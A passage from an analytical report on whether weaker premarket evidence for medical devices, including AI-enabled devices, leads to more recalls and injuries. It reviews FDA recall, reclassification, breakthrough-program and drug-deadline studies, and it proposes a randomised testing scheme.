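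In these data, devices with better studies were recalled more often, but the numbers are so small that a couple of recalls more or fewer would change the result. There is still good reason to expect this pattern, because makers tend to run stronger studies on riskier products.

A much larger study of medical devices of all kinds found the same thing. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 28,556 devices that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. PMA normally requires clinical evidence, yet the hazard of a recall was 2.74 times as high for PMA devices as for 510(k) devices, and the hazard of a class I recall, the most serious kind, was 7.30 times as high. Nine years after authorisation, an estimated 32% of PMA devices had been recalled, compared with 13% of 510(k) devices.

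PMA devices such as pacemakers can be recalled more often without clinical trials making them dangerous. They carry the highest risk, so a fault that would be a nuisance in a wheelchair leads to a recall, and they are more often studied after approval. The FDA also files every recall of a modified PMA device under the original approval, even if a later change caused the fault, while a 510(k) device that changes significantly gets a new number. One PMA record can therefore include problems from many versions of a device.

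Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that 510(k) devices were riskier. According to Dubin and colleagues, most of them had looked only at recalled devices. About 97% of those had come through the 510(k) route, but so had 99% of all devices, so the high share among recalls is not evidence that 510(k) devices are riskier.

For AI devices, risk and hardware could distort the comparison in opposite directions. The benefit of testing will look smaller than it is if riskier products have both better studies and more recalls, and larger than it is if products with hardware have fewer studies and more recalls. Researchers would have to measure both risk and hardware to know which effect is larger, and neither AI study did this fully. Ren and colleagues recorded hardware but acknowledge that they did not account for differences in risk class or intended function.

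Dubin and colleagues found that makers recalled 16% of all radiology devices in their study, and radiology was the only specialty with a significantly higher recall risk than orthopaedics. The recall rate for AI devices, about three quarters of which are in radiology, is lower, at 5% to 6%, but many of them have had less time on the market. There is no sign in these studies that makers recall AI devices unusually often.

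### What makers recall AI devices for

A clinical study can only prevent the kinds of fault it tests for. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the recorded causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Software caused 46% of them, compared with 9% of recalls for 510(k) devices in general. Companies were still investigating the cause of another 23% of the AI device recalls.

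A software fault in an AI device is not necessarily a fault in the AI. The benefit-risk study gives an example of a fault for each of its 40 recalled devices. One program could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and others displayed flipped images. Several faults were mechanical: a scanner's locking mechanism failed, a probe handle could crack, and lubricating grease left marks on images of the head. Only a few examples involve wrong medical answers, such as a product whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis. One product accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls, so a single device can heavily affect the count.

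Lee and colleagues classified 109 of their 182 recall events as diagnostic or measurement errors, a category that seems broad enough to include a flipped image or a misplaced decimal point as well as mistakes by the AI itself. An accuracy test on 300 archived scans would probably reveal low sensitivity, but it would not reveal a handle that cracks after a year, and it might miss a program that mixes up patients only when two doctors use it at once.

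Many AI errors never lead to a recall. The older mammography software led to more biopsies in healthy women while working as designed, so its makers had no defect to correct. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, so a company that fixes a bad algorithm quietly looks safer in the data than one that announces the fix. Epic's first sepsis model had no FDA clearance, so it could not appear in these studies regardless of how many patients it missed.

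Even a recall's severity class is a poor guide to how much harm the device caused. Dubin and colleagues point out that the recall of DePuy's metal hip implant was only class II, yet the implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that was cleared in the same year and had a class I recall. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive device that had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall.

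A low recall count can mean a good product, a product with few users, or a maker that isn't looking for problems. A company that reviews every complaint and reruns its tests each month will find more faults than one that does neither. If regulators or hospitals judged companies by recall counts alone, they would penalise the more careful company.

### What injury reports add

Recalls depend partly on someone reporting a problem. In the benefit-risk study, makers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with an adverse event report in MAUDE, but only 26 of the 655 without one. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death.

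Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Anyone relying on those databases for a warning of these recalls would have had none. The researchers matched records by maker and product name, so they may have missed some.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and other microbes, with 319, and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, with 275. The paper also attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its table attributes only 82% to the four most-reported types of product.

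The makers of those two products may be the most diligent at reporting or have the most customers, so the products are not necessarily the worst. Many of the glucose meter's reports described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. The two reports classified as deaths both concerned people who had owned the meter, but neither report gave any indication that the meter was involved.

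It can be hard to tell from a report whether the AI was at fault. In 2019 a hospital patient got a reassuring result from HeartFlow, which analyses heart scans. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result was wrong. HeartFlow investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. The distinction makes little difference to a patient, because the product includes both the analyst's work and the software, but it matters to a regulator deciding what needs fixing.

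Many reports lack useful details. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) describes a review of 429 reports, of which 108 were potentially related to AI and 148 had too little information to tell.

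The biggest gap in a system built on individual reports is that it misses errors no single case can reveal. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no individual result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease still has a 20% chance of being healthy. The system also misses tools that doctors find useless and ignore, since nobody thinks of that as a malfunction.

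Even an obvious error may go unreported. Staff may not connect an injury with a device or know how to report it, and many work in places where reporting isn't customary, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. The FDA says the system it is introducing to replace MAUDE will publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. That should help people spot a cluster of injuries sooner, but it won't supply the missing details or show how many times clinicians used each product.

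Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have retrained the software or hospitals have started using it on different patients. Makers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. These steps would help with errors that affect whole groups of patients, if FDA staff have time to read the updates.

### A better test

Researchers could learn more from past recalls by separating faults that a clinical study might have caught, such as low sensitivity, from faults that it could not have caught, such as a cracked handle. If devices without a study have more recalls of both kinds, something else must explain at least part of the gap in recalls, perhaps hardware or a generally careless company. If they have more of only the first kind, missing evidence becomes a much more plausible cause. Researchers should also compare software with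 software, account for the number of hospitals using each product, and not adjust for anything that happens after the sale.

Recalls of AI software are too rare to give a precise answer. Makers had recalled about 2% of the software-only devices. A study would need about 1,140 devices with evidence and as many without to reliably detect that missing evidence doubles this rate to 4%. The whole FDA list had only 1,614 devices in September 2026, including those with hardware. Measuring how often each product is wrong in ordinary use would be better, because that is what patients care about.

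Even a good measure of errors would not show whether testing reduces them if makers chose which products to test, because companies that run good studies probably also write better software. The FDA could avoid this problem by randomly choosing half of the applicants and asking them to run their software silently at several hospitals for a few weeks before clearance. It would review the other half as it does now. A year after each product went on sale, independent experts who did not know which group it was in would check it on recent cases from hospitals that use it.

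Random assignment would even out differences in hardware, risk and the quality of the makers. If the experts found a serious fault in 20% of the ordinary group and 10% of the other group, about 200 products in each would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, so it could enrol the 400 needed in about 14 months if nearly all of them were suitable. Companies might object to being randomly assigned to the longer route, and the FDA might need new legal powers to impose it, but the agency could make the scheme more attractive by paying for the test.

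Lee and colleagues recommend prospective testing, or clearances that lapse unless confirming data are provided. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a prospective study with at least 500 participants around the time of clearance, followed by an outcome trial with at least 2,000. There are good arguments for such rules, but the recall data are not among the strongest. The proposed trials may also be too small to detect changes in the most important outcomes. A trial would need more than 13,000 patients to reliably detect a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%.

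The random scheme would cost less per product, and it would let the FDA measure the drawbacks of caution as well as the benefits. The FDA could record how many weeks the silent test added, how many makers improved their software because of it, and how many gave up on a product that later worked well elsewhere.

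## Did looser review of other medical products cause more harm?

Recall counts for AI devices can't show whether releasing them with little evidence causes faults. A fairer comparison is possible when a regulator relaxes the rules for some products but not for similar ones. Researchers have found several such cases among ordinary medical devices and medicines, and some of the results are relevant to AI.

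### Device types that moved to a lower class

The most thorough of these studies is *Regulating the Innovators* (2025) by Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University. Rogers used the fact that the FDA assigns a risk class to each type of device and sometimes changes that class.

Rogers studied two kinds of change. In the first, the FDA chose on its own initiative to move 12 device types from class III to class II, so makers could file a 510(k) instead of running the trials that PMA normally requires. These included soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines. The second came in 1996 and 1998, when the FDA moved dozens of simpler types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, from class II to class I and stopped reviewing them before sale.

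The method compares changes over time. If yearly patents for a reclassified type rise from 8 to 23, while patents for comparable types rise from 8 to 11, Rogers attributes the difference of 12 patents a year to the new class. This works only if the comparable types show what would have happened anyway, so he used three comparison groups:

- types that the FDA moved in the same way, but only after the period he studied
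- types that treat similar illnesses and carry similar risks
- types that never moved but had the closest figures in the five years before the change

Rogers prefers the last of these, the "matched" group. Patents in the reclassified and matched types followed similar trends for ten years before the change, which supports the comparison. Makers also had trouble predicting when the FDA would act. The agency took about a decade to announce the change for contact lenses, partly because the evidence was in confidential company files.

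Innovation rose sharply after the FDA moved device types from class III to class II. Makers had been filing about eight patents a year for each type, and they filed 12 to 25 more after the change. Submissions of new devices rose from about one a year to about four. A company new to the FDA had entered each type about once in 14 years, and afterwards one entered about every two years. Submissions rose by about 850% among the makers with the least FDA experience, compared with 50% among the most experienced.

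Moves from class II to class I had smaller effects. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by roughly 30%, but the drop was less than half as large when human coders rather than a language model matched devices to procedures.

### What happened to injuries

Rogers measured safety mainly by counting serious events in MAUDE, the FDA's database of reported problems. The table shows yearly reports for each device type. An asterisk marks a change that would be unlikely to arise by chance, at the usual 5% standard.

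| | Average before | Change against matched types | Change against similar types | Change against types moved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | | | |
| Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | +0.89 | −0.61 |
| **Class II to I** | | | | |
| Hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
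| Deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −7.08* |

In the first group, eight of the nine estimates show an increase, and the rise in hospitalisations is statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers. Three more hospitalisation reports a year for each of 12 types is about 36 a year in total. Rogers still says that severe events did not increase in this group. When he combined all the serious events, the rise was small enough to be chance.

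Makers were bringing out about four times as many new devices, so reports may have risen because more people were using them, not because each patient was in more danger. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to calculate a rate per procedure. The study therefore cannot show whether the devices became riskier when makers no longer had to run the stricter trials.

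Surprisingly, all nine estimates for the second group are negative. Taken at face value, they mean that devices became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them.

### A change in the database

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, questioned these falls in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discussed an earlier version of the paper. He compared the estimated effects with the averages before the change. The estimated fall in hospitalisation reports was 1.77 a year per device type, which is impossible because the average before the change was only 0.14.

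The figures make sense only if reports rose in both groups. Suppose reports rose from 0.14 to 0.87 a year for the reclassified types and from 0.14 to 2.64 for the comparison types. The reclassified types would then show a "fall" of 1.77 relative to the comparison types, even though their reports had increased sixfold.

Reports did rise for all device types in those years, because the FDA's database began to include reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, when the FDA was also moving many types to class I. Fiedler argued that similar numbers before 1996 are weak evidence of what would have happened afterwards, when the database worked differently. If manufacturers of the comparison types had more to report, the types moved to class I would appear to have become safer even if patients were no safer.

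The December 2025 version partly concedes this. Rogers writes that the expansion probably contributed to the large relative falls immediately after the change. He then gives several reasons to think that some of the improvement was real:

- Serious reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 expansion didn't affect, also fell.
- For 15 types that he could link to insurance claims, the fall was at least as large after he divided reports by the number of procedures.
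- Recalls, which he could count from 2000, were similar in the two groups until about seven years after the change. They then fell to about half the comparison level in the reclassified types.

The first two points answer much of Fiedler's objection. The recall figures are less convincing, because makers sometimes recall a product after breaking a rule, such as by changing it without a new clearance. The maker of a device that needs no clearance can't break that rule, so recalls could fall without the device getting any safer. The evidence makes a large rise in injuries unlikely for these simple devices, but the size of the improvement is doubtful.

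Fiedler also objected that the FDA did not choose typical devices. Those it moved out of class III had very different profiles from the ones it left there. For class II, he asked why the FDA had treated the matched types differently if they were so similar. Rogers agrees that his estimates apply to the lower-risk types within each class. One of the FDA's criteria in 1998 was that a type had no reported deaths in earlier years.

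Fiedler also called the overall economic benefit "murky". A February 2023 version of Rogers's work put the possible forgone benefits at up to $55 billion a year across class II. The 2025 version gives about $53 million a year for each reclassified type, but this estimate still depends on how much of a patent's market value counts as a gain to society.

### Why might unreviewed devices become safer?

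Rogers's first explanation is that makers became easier to sue. In the early 1990s, a company with a 510(k) clearance could often cite it as a defense in court. The maker of a class I device had no clearance to cite, so it had more to lose from an injury and more reason to prevent one.

Two findings support this. Large companies, which can pay large damages, became more than 150% more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety, while small companies, which can escape a big claim through bankruptcy, changed less. Serious events also fell less among small companies. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 other types of device from class II to class I. Most of their makers had no such legal defence to lose, and Rogers found no significant change in injuries, deaths or recalls.

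The timing of the earlier changes somewhat complicates this explanation. In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the defence for 510(k) devices in general, so makers whose products stayed in class II also lost some protection. The gap in legal exposure between the groups may have been smaller than Rogers assumes, or may not have lasted long.

Even if the explanation is right, the reform increased innovation most among small, inexperienced firms, while the safety gains came mainly from large ones. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that expects to pay claims will ask about safety before selling a policy.

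His second explanation is maturity. When a device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, so testing before sale reveals a lot. Once it has been used for decades, engineers have written the known failures into technical standards, and another review adds less. Rogers estimated the age of each device type from its first published study, patent or FDA submission. Older types did better after reclassification. His fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at about 30 years for moves from class III to II and 63 years for moves from class II to I.

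These thresholds are rough. The first depends on a few device types, and in an alternative analysis the link between age and safety could have been due to chance for both moves. The general pattern is plausible, but the exact ages are a weak basis for a rule.

### Which of these results apply to AI?

If the FDA exempted some AI software from review, small companies would probably bring out more products. The increase might be smaller than it was for devices that left class III, because the makers of those devices no longer had to run far more expensive trials.

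Rogers's reassuring safety result applies less well to medical AI. When a hospital bed collapses, the patient knows what happened and who made the bed, but when triage software misses a bleed, there may never be a lawsuit or a report. A similar study of AI could therefore find no rise in reported injuries even if patients were being harmed.

Makers of AI devices would also have less legal protection to lose. Johnson (2026) explains in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* that PMA shields a device from many claims under state law, but 510(k) clearance generally doesn't on its own. Nearly all AI devices on the FDA's list have 510(k) clearance. Some may have partial protection because the FDA has set special controls for their type, but Harrison.ai's petition would have removed review and kept those controls, so it wouldn't have made the company any easier to sue.

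The 2015 reclassification is therefore the closer precedent on liability. Patenting by new firms nearly doubled within two years, while injuries and recalls did not measurably change. Because the FDA had picked the 2015 types for their low risk, this result is encouraging for very simple AI products, such as software that measures the length of a bone, but is weak evidence about a product that looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray.

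Maturity is hard to judge for software. Rogers's method would date computer-aided mammography from its first study or patent, decades ago, but newer products work differently from the older ones and can fail in different ways. The age of the underlying technique would be a better guide than the age of the product category, and the technique behind generative AI is only a few years old.

Rogers's data end too early to cover a 2020 change that offers a closer test for AI. That year, the FDA reclassified software that detects suspicious areas on mammograms and some other images, moving it from class III to class II. Researchers could compare accuracy at hospitals that bought products cleared before the change with accuracy at those that bought products cleared after it, using scans whose correct reading is now known. This would not rely on injury reports.

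### Devices that reached Europe first

Europe and the United States offer another comparison because for years they required different evidence for high-risk devices. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) reviewed 20 studies and reports on the two systems. In one of them, 46 devices that needed premarket approval (PMA) in the United States reached Europe about three years earlier. For devices on the 510(k) route, the average lag was about four months, and it shrank to 18 days by 2010.

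The gap in evidence therefore mainly concerned high-risk products such as heart implants. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found lags of three to seven years for heart and blood vessel devices. Of 27 products newly on sale in Europe, only seven also had FDA approval.

The best-known safety comparison is a 2016 study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues, which the cardiology news site TCTMD covered in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. The study followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that European bodies certified between 2005 and 2010.

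| | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| Approved first in Europe | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| Approved first in the United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between the devices, the researchers estimated that alerts and recalls came 2.9 times as fast for the devices approved first in Europe. The 95% interval was 1.4 to 6.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

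Selection is a likelier explanation. The Europe-first group includes 103 devices that the FDA never approved, and some of their makers may have stayed away because they expected a proper trial to go badly. If so, the American rules protected American patients by keeping weak products out, but another trial in Europe might not have made those devices perform any better. Alternatively, trials may have exposed faults that makers then fixed before selling in the United States. Either explanation would support stricter review, but only the second would mean that testing improves a given product.

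Alerts are also a poor measure of injury, and the study didn't weigh them against the benefits of earlier access, such as a patient getting a good heart valve three years sooner.

An industry-funded comparison reached a milder conclusion, estimating about 105 high-risk recalls in Europe between 2005 and 2009, close to the American total. But Kramer and colleagues point out that Europe had approved more devices, so similar totals do not mean similar rates. They also doubt that recalls are a good measure of either system, because a recall can affect a few patients or millions.

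Secrecy in Europe made a better comparison difficult. When British researchers asked manufacturers for the evidence behind recalled devices, only 2% supplied any. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, one private notified body replied by e-mail that notified bodies work on behalf of manufacturers and consider clinical data "commercially sensitive".

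For AI software, these studies mostly support caution about high-risk uses. They compare large and small trials of implants, whereas many AI products in both Europe and America are tested on archived scans. The European rules have also changed since, so the results can't show whether a device certified in Europe today is riskier than an American one.

### Faster decisions or less evidence?

A regulator can speed up access by deciding sooner on the same evidence, for example by hiring more reviewers, or by accepting less evidence. Deciding sooner risks hurried mistakes, while accepting less evidence leaves even a careful reviewer with less to go on. Many fast-track schemes, and many claims about them, mix the two.

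The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program is one example. Congress wrote it into law in 2016 for devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. A device must also meet one of four criteria, such as having no approved alternative or being in patients' best interest.

Makers that get in have more contact with FDA staff and move to the front of the review queue, which need not change the evidence. But the FDA may also accept a more flexible trial design and let a maker seeking PMA collect some of the data after the device goes on sale. If the company has a good record, the FDA may inspect the factory up to 12 months after approval.

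Gupte, Nitave and Gobburu (2025), in *Regulatory landscape of accelerated approval pathways for medical devices*, compared average decision times.

| Route | Breakthrough devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | 230 days | 399 days |
| De Novo | 262 days | 338 days |
| 510(k) | 152 days | 150 days |

The programme seems to save more than five months on a PMA but no time on a 510(k), the route most AI devices use. More than half of the breakthrough devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 came through a 510(k). Their makers may still save time earlier, while planning tests, and may find it easier to attract investors.

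Trials can take much longer than review. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, found that the main trial lasted a median of three years for 27 innovative devices approved through an earlier scheme. A company that wants a high-risk device on the market much sooner will therefore press for a shorter trial, which usually means less evidence.

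### Are breakthrough devices recalled more often?

By June 2025 the FDA had given the designation to 1,176 devices and authorised 160 of them. Johnson found that makers had recalled 17 of the 160, or about 11%. The only Class I recall was for a heart valve system whose delivery catheter could break during the procedure. Six patients were affected, and at least one was injured but survived.

People have interpreted these recall numbers in opposite ways. In a somewhat earlier count, Gupte and colleagues found eight recalls among 128 devices and took this as a sign of a strong safety profile. Johnson thinks a recall rate of one in ten deserves more attention, although he accepts in Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) that recalls do not establish how safe the devices are.

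Neither count has a comparison group. The FDA had authorised 96 of the 160 devices since the start of 2023, so most had been on sale for less than three years, and their eventual recall rate will be higher than 11%. These devices also treat more serious conditions than most devices do, so a higher recall rate than average would not by itself show that the programme had let through worse products.

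Devices approved under an earlier scheme, priority review, have been compared with other devices. *Priority reviews for class III devices increase likelihood of recalls, study finds* (Mezher, 2020) covers all 230 class III devices approved between 2005 and 2015. Makers recalled 62% of the 29 priority devices, a median of 6.5 months sooner after launch than the other 201, of which they recalled 30%. The study's researchers blamed an emphasis on speed.

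In the study, priority reviews took a median of 21 months, compared with 14 for standard ones, so the FDA had spent longer on the devices that makers later recalled more often. The more likely reason for the extra recalls is that the priority devices were newer and more complex. The study shows that novel devices need close watching after sale, but it isn't evidence that faster review causes harm.

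A newer study, *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026), found no clear link between breakthrough status and serious recalls. It followed 193 devices that received PMA between 2014 and 2023, of which 68 (35%) had serious recalls by July 2025. The study can't rule out a moderate effect, because by Gupte's counts at most about 30 of the devices had breakthrough status. Their recall rate would have needed to be nearly 20 percentage points higher than that of the other devices to be distinguishable from chance.

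The results on trial design are more relevant to whether less evidence leads to more harm. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 33.3% of devices whose main trial had no control group had a class I recall, compared with 12.4% where the trial used an older comparison group and 6.3% where it compared patients treated at the same time. Advocates of stronger trials would expect this pattern, but only 20 devices had a class I recall. Life-sustaining devices also had more of these recalls regardless of trial design, and makers may find controlled trials hardest to run for such devices.

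The main trials followed patients for a median of six to nine months, but the median recall came 2.6 years after approval, so even a good trial of that length would miss many faults. Changes made after approval may add others. Schmitt (2023), in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests*, reports that devices whose makers had filed for changes had about a 30% higher risk of recall. Popular products probably get both more changes and more complaints, so the changes may not be the whole cause.

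Outsiders usually can't find out which devices in the breakthrough programme reached the market with less evidence, though this is what they most need to know about it. Johnson found only three FDA summaries that mentioned whether the programme had altered a device's trial or other requirements, and only one gave much detail. If the FDA published this information for every breakthrough device, researchers could compare those that had a full trial with those that had part of it postponed.

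Two other findings suggest the programme needs closer supervision. Johnson cites research showing that manufacturers were twice as likely to report a death late if it involved a breakthrough device. A study of 75 breakthrough treatments, reported by RAPS, cast doubt on whether the programme was delivering devices with "substantial advantages over existing alternatives". Patients gain little from early access to a device that offers little advantage, so they have less reason to accept extra uncertainty.

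### Drug reviews with a deadline

Medicines offer a cleaner test of faster review. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to aim for fixed deadlines. Companies still had to show that their drugs were safe and effective. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times had fallen from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

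Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that deadlines led to rushed decisions. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes how he and two colleagues studied approval times for all new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the deadlines took effect, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them. In the original results, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal compared with drugs approved at other times. The 95% interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

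Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the finding and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter corrected them, said the agency's own records also had errors, and stood by the conclusion. The revised figures show that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

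The 15% rate represents only about 13 drugs, which is why corrections to individual records mattered so much. If four of the 13 had actually been approved at another time, the rate would drop to about 11%.

The pattern could also arise if reviewers approve the easy cases early and argue over the doubtful ones until the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Deadlines could still be making things worse, but the study would overstate their effect.

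Even if Carpenter is right, the harm would come from having to decide when time runs out, rather than from fast review in itself. The comparison is between drugs approved close to a deadline and drugs approved at other times, including some that the FDA approved quickly. The agency could reduce the harm with more staff or a short extension for difficult cases. Reviewers of AI devices already have something like an extension, because the 90-day clock for a 510(k) stops while the maker answers questions.

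Faster drug review also brought benefits, which Carpenter's study did not try to measure. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. Subtracting the highest loss from the lowest gain still leaves a net gain of about 84,000 years. The loss estimate excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and the gain estimate depends on how much each drug really helped. Still, the results suggest that faster review of the same evidence did considerably more good than harm.

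### Drugs approved on less evidence

That favourable result does not extend to schemes that lower the evidence required. For medicines, *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* distinguishes these schemes from those that only speed up review. Priority review shortens the FDA's review time from ten months to six. Accelerated approval and the breakthrough scheme for drugs let the agency decide based on preliminary evidence, often using a substitute measure such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival.

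*The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* reports that a review of drugs approved with the FDA's breakthrough designation from 2012 to 2017 suggested that speed sometimes weakened the evidence. The FDA replied that the designation itself was not the reason, and that the agency has to be pragmatic about what evidence it can expect. That is reasonable when a disease is rare and fatal, since a large trial might take longer than most patients have to live.

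The companies are supposed to complete the required trials after approval. Johnson describes studies showing that some never do, others finish much later than agreed, and some trials fail to confirm that the drug helps. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran a further trial. The company finished the trial three years late, and the results did not show that the drug worked. It then refused to withdraw Makena voluntarily and fought the FDA's attempt to remove it from the market.

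The FDA withdrew Makena's approval in 2023, after doctors had been able to prescribe it for 12 years. If the approval had been set to expire unless the trial succeeded, sales would have ended without a dispute. TEMPO also has no fixed end date, so it could run into the same problem.
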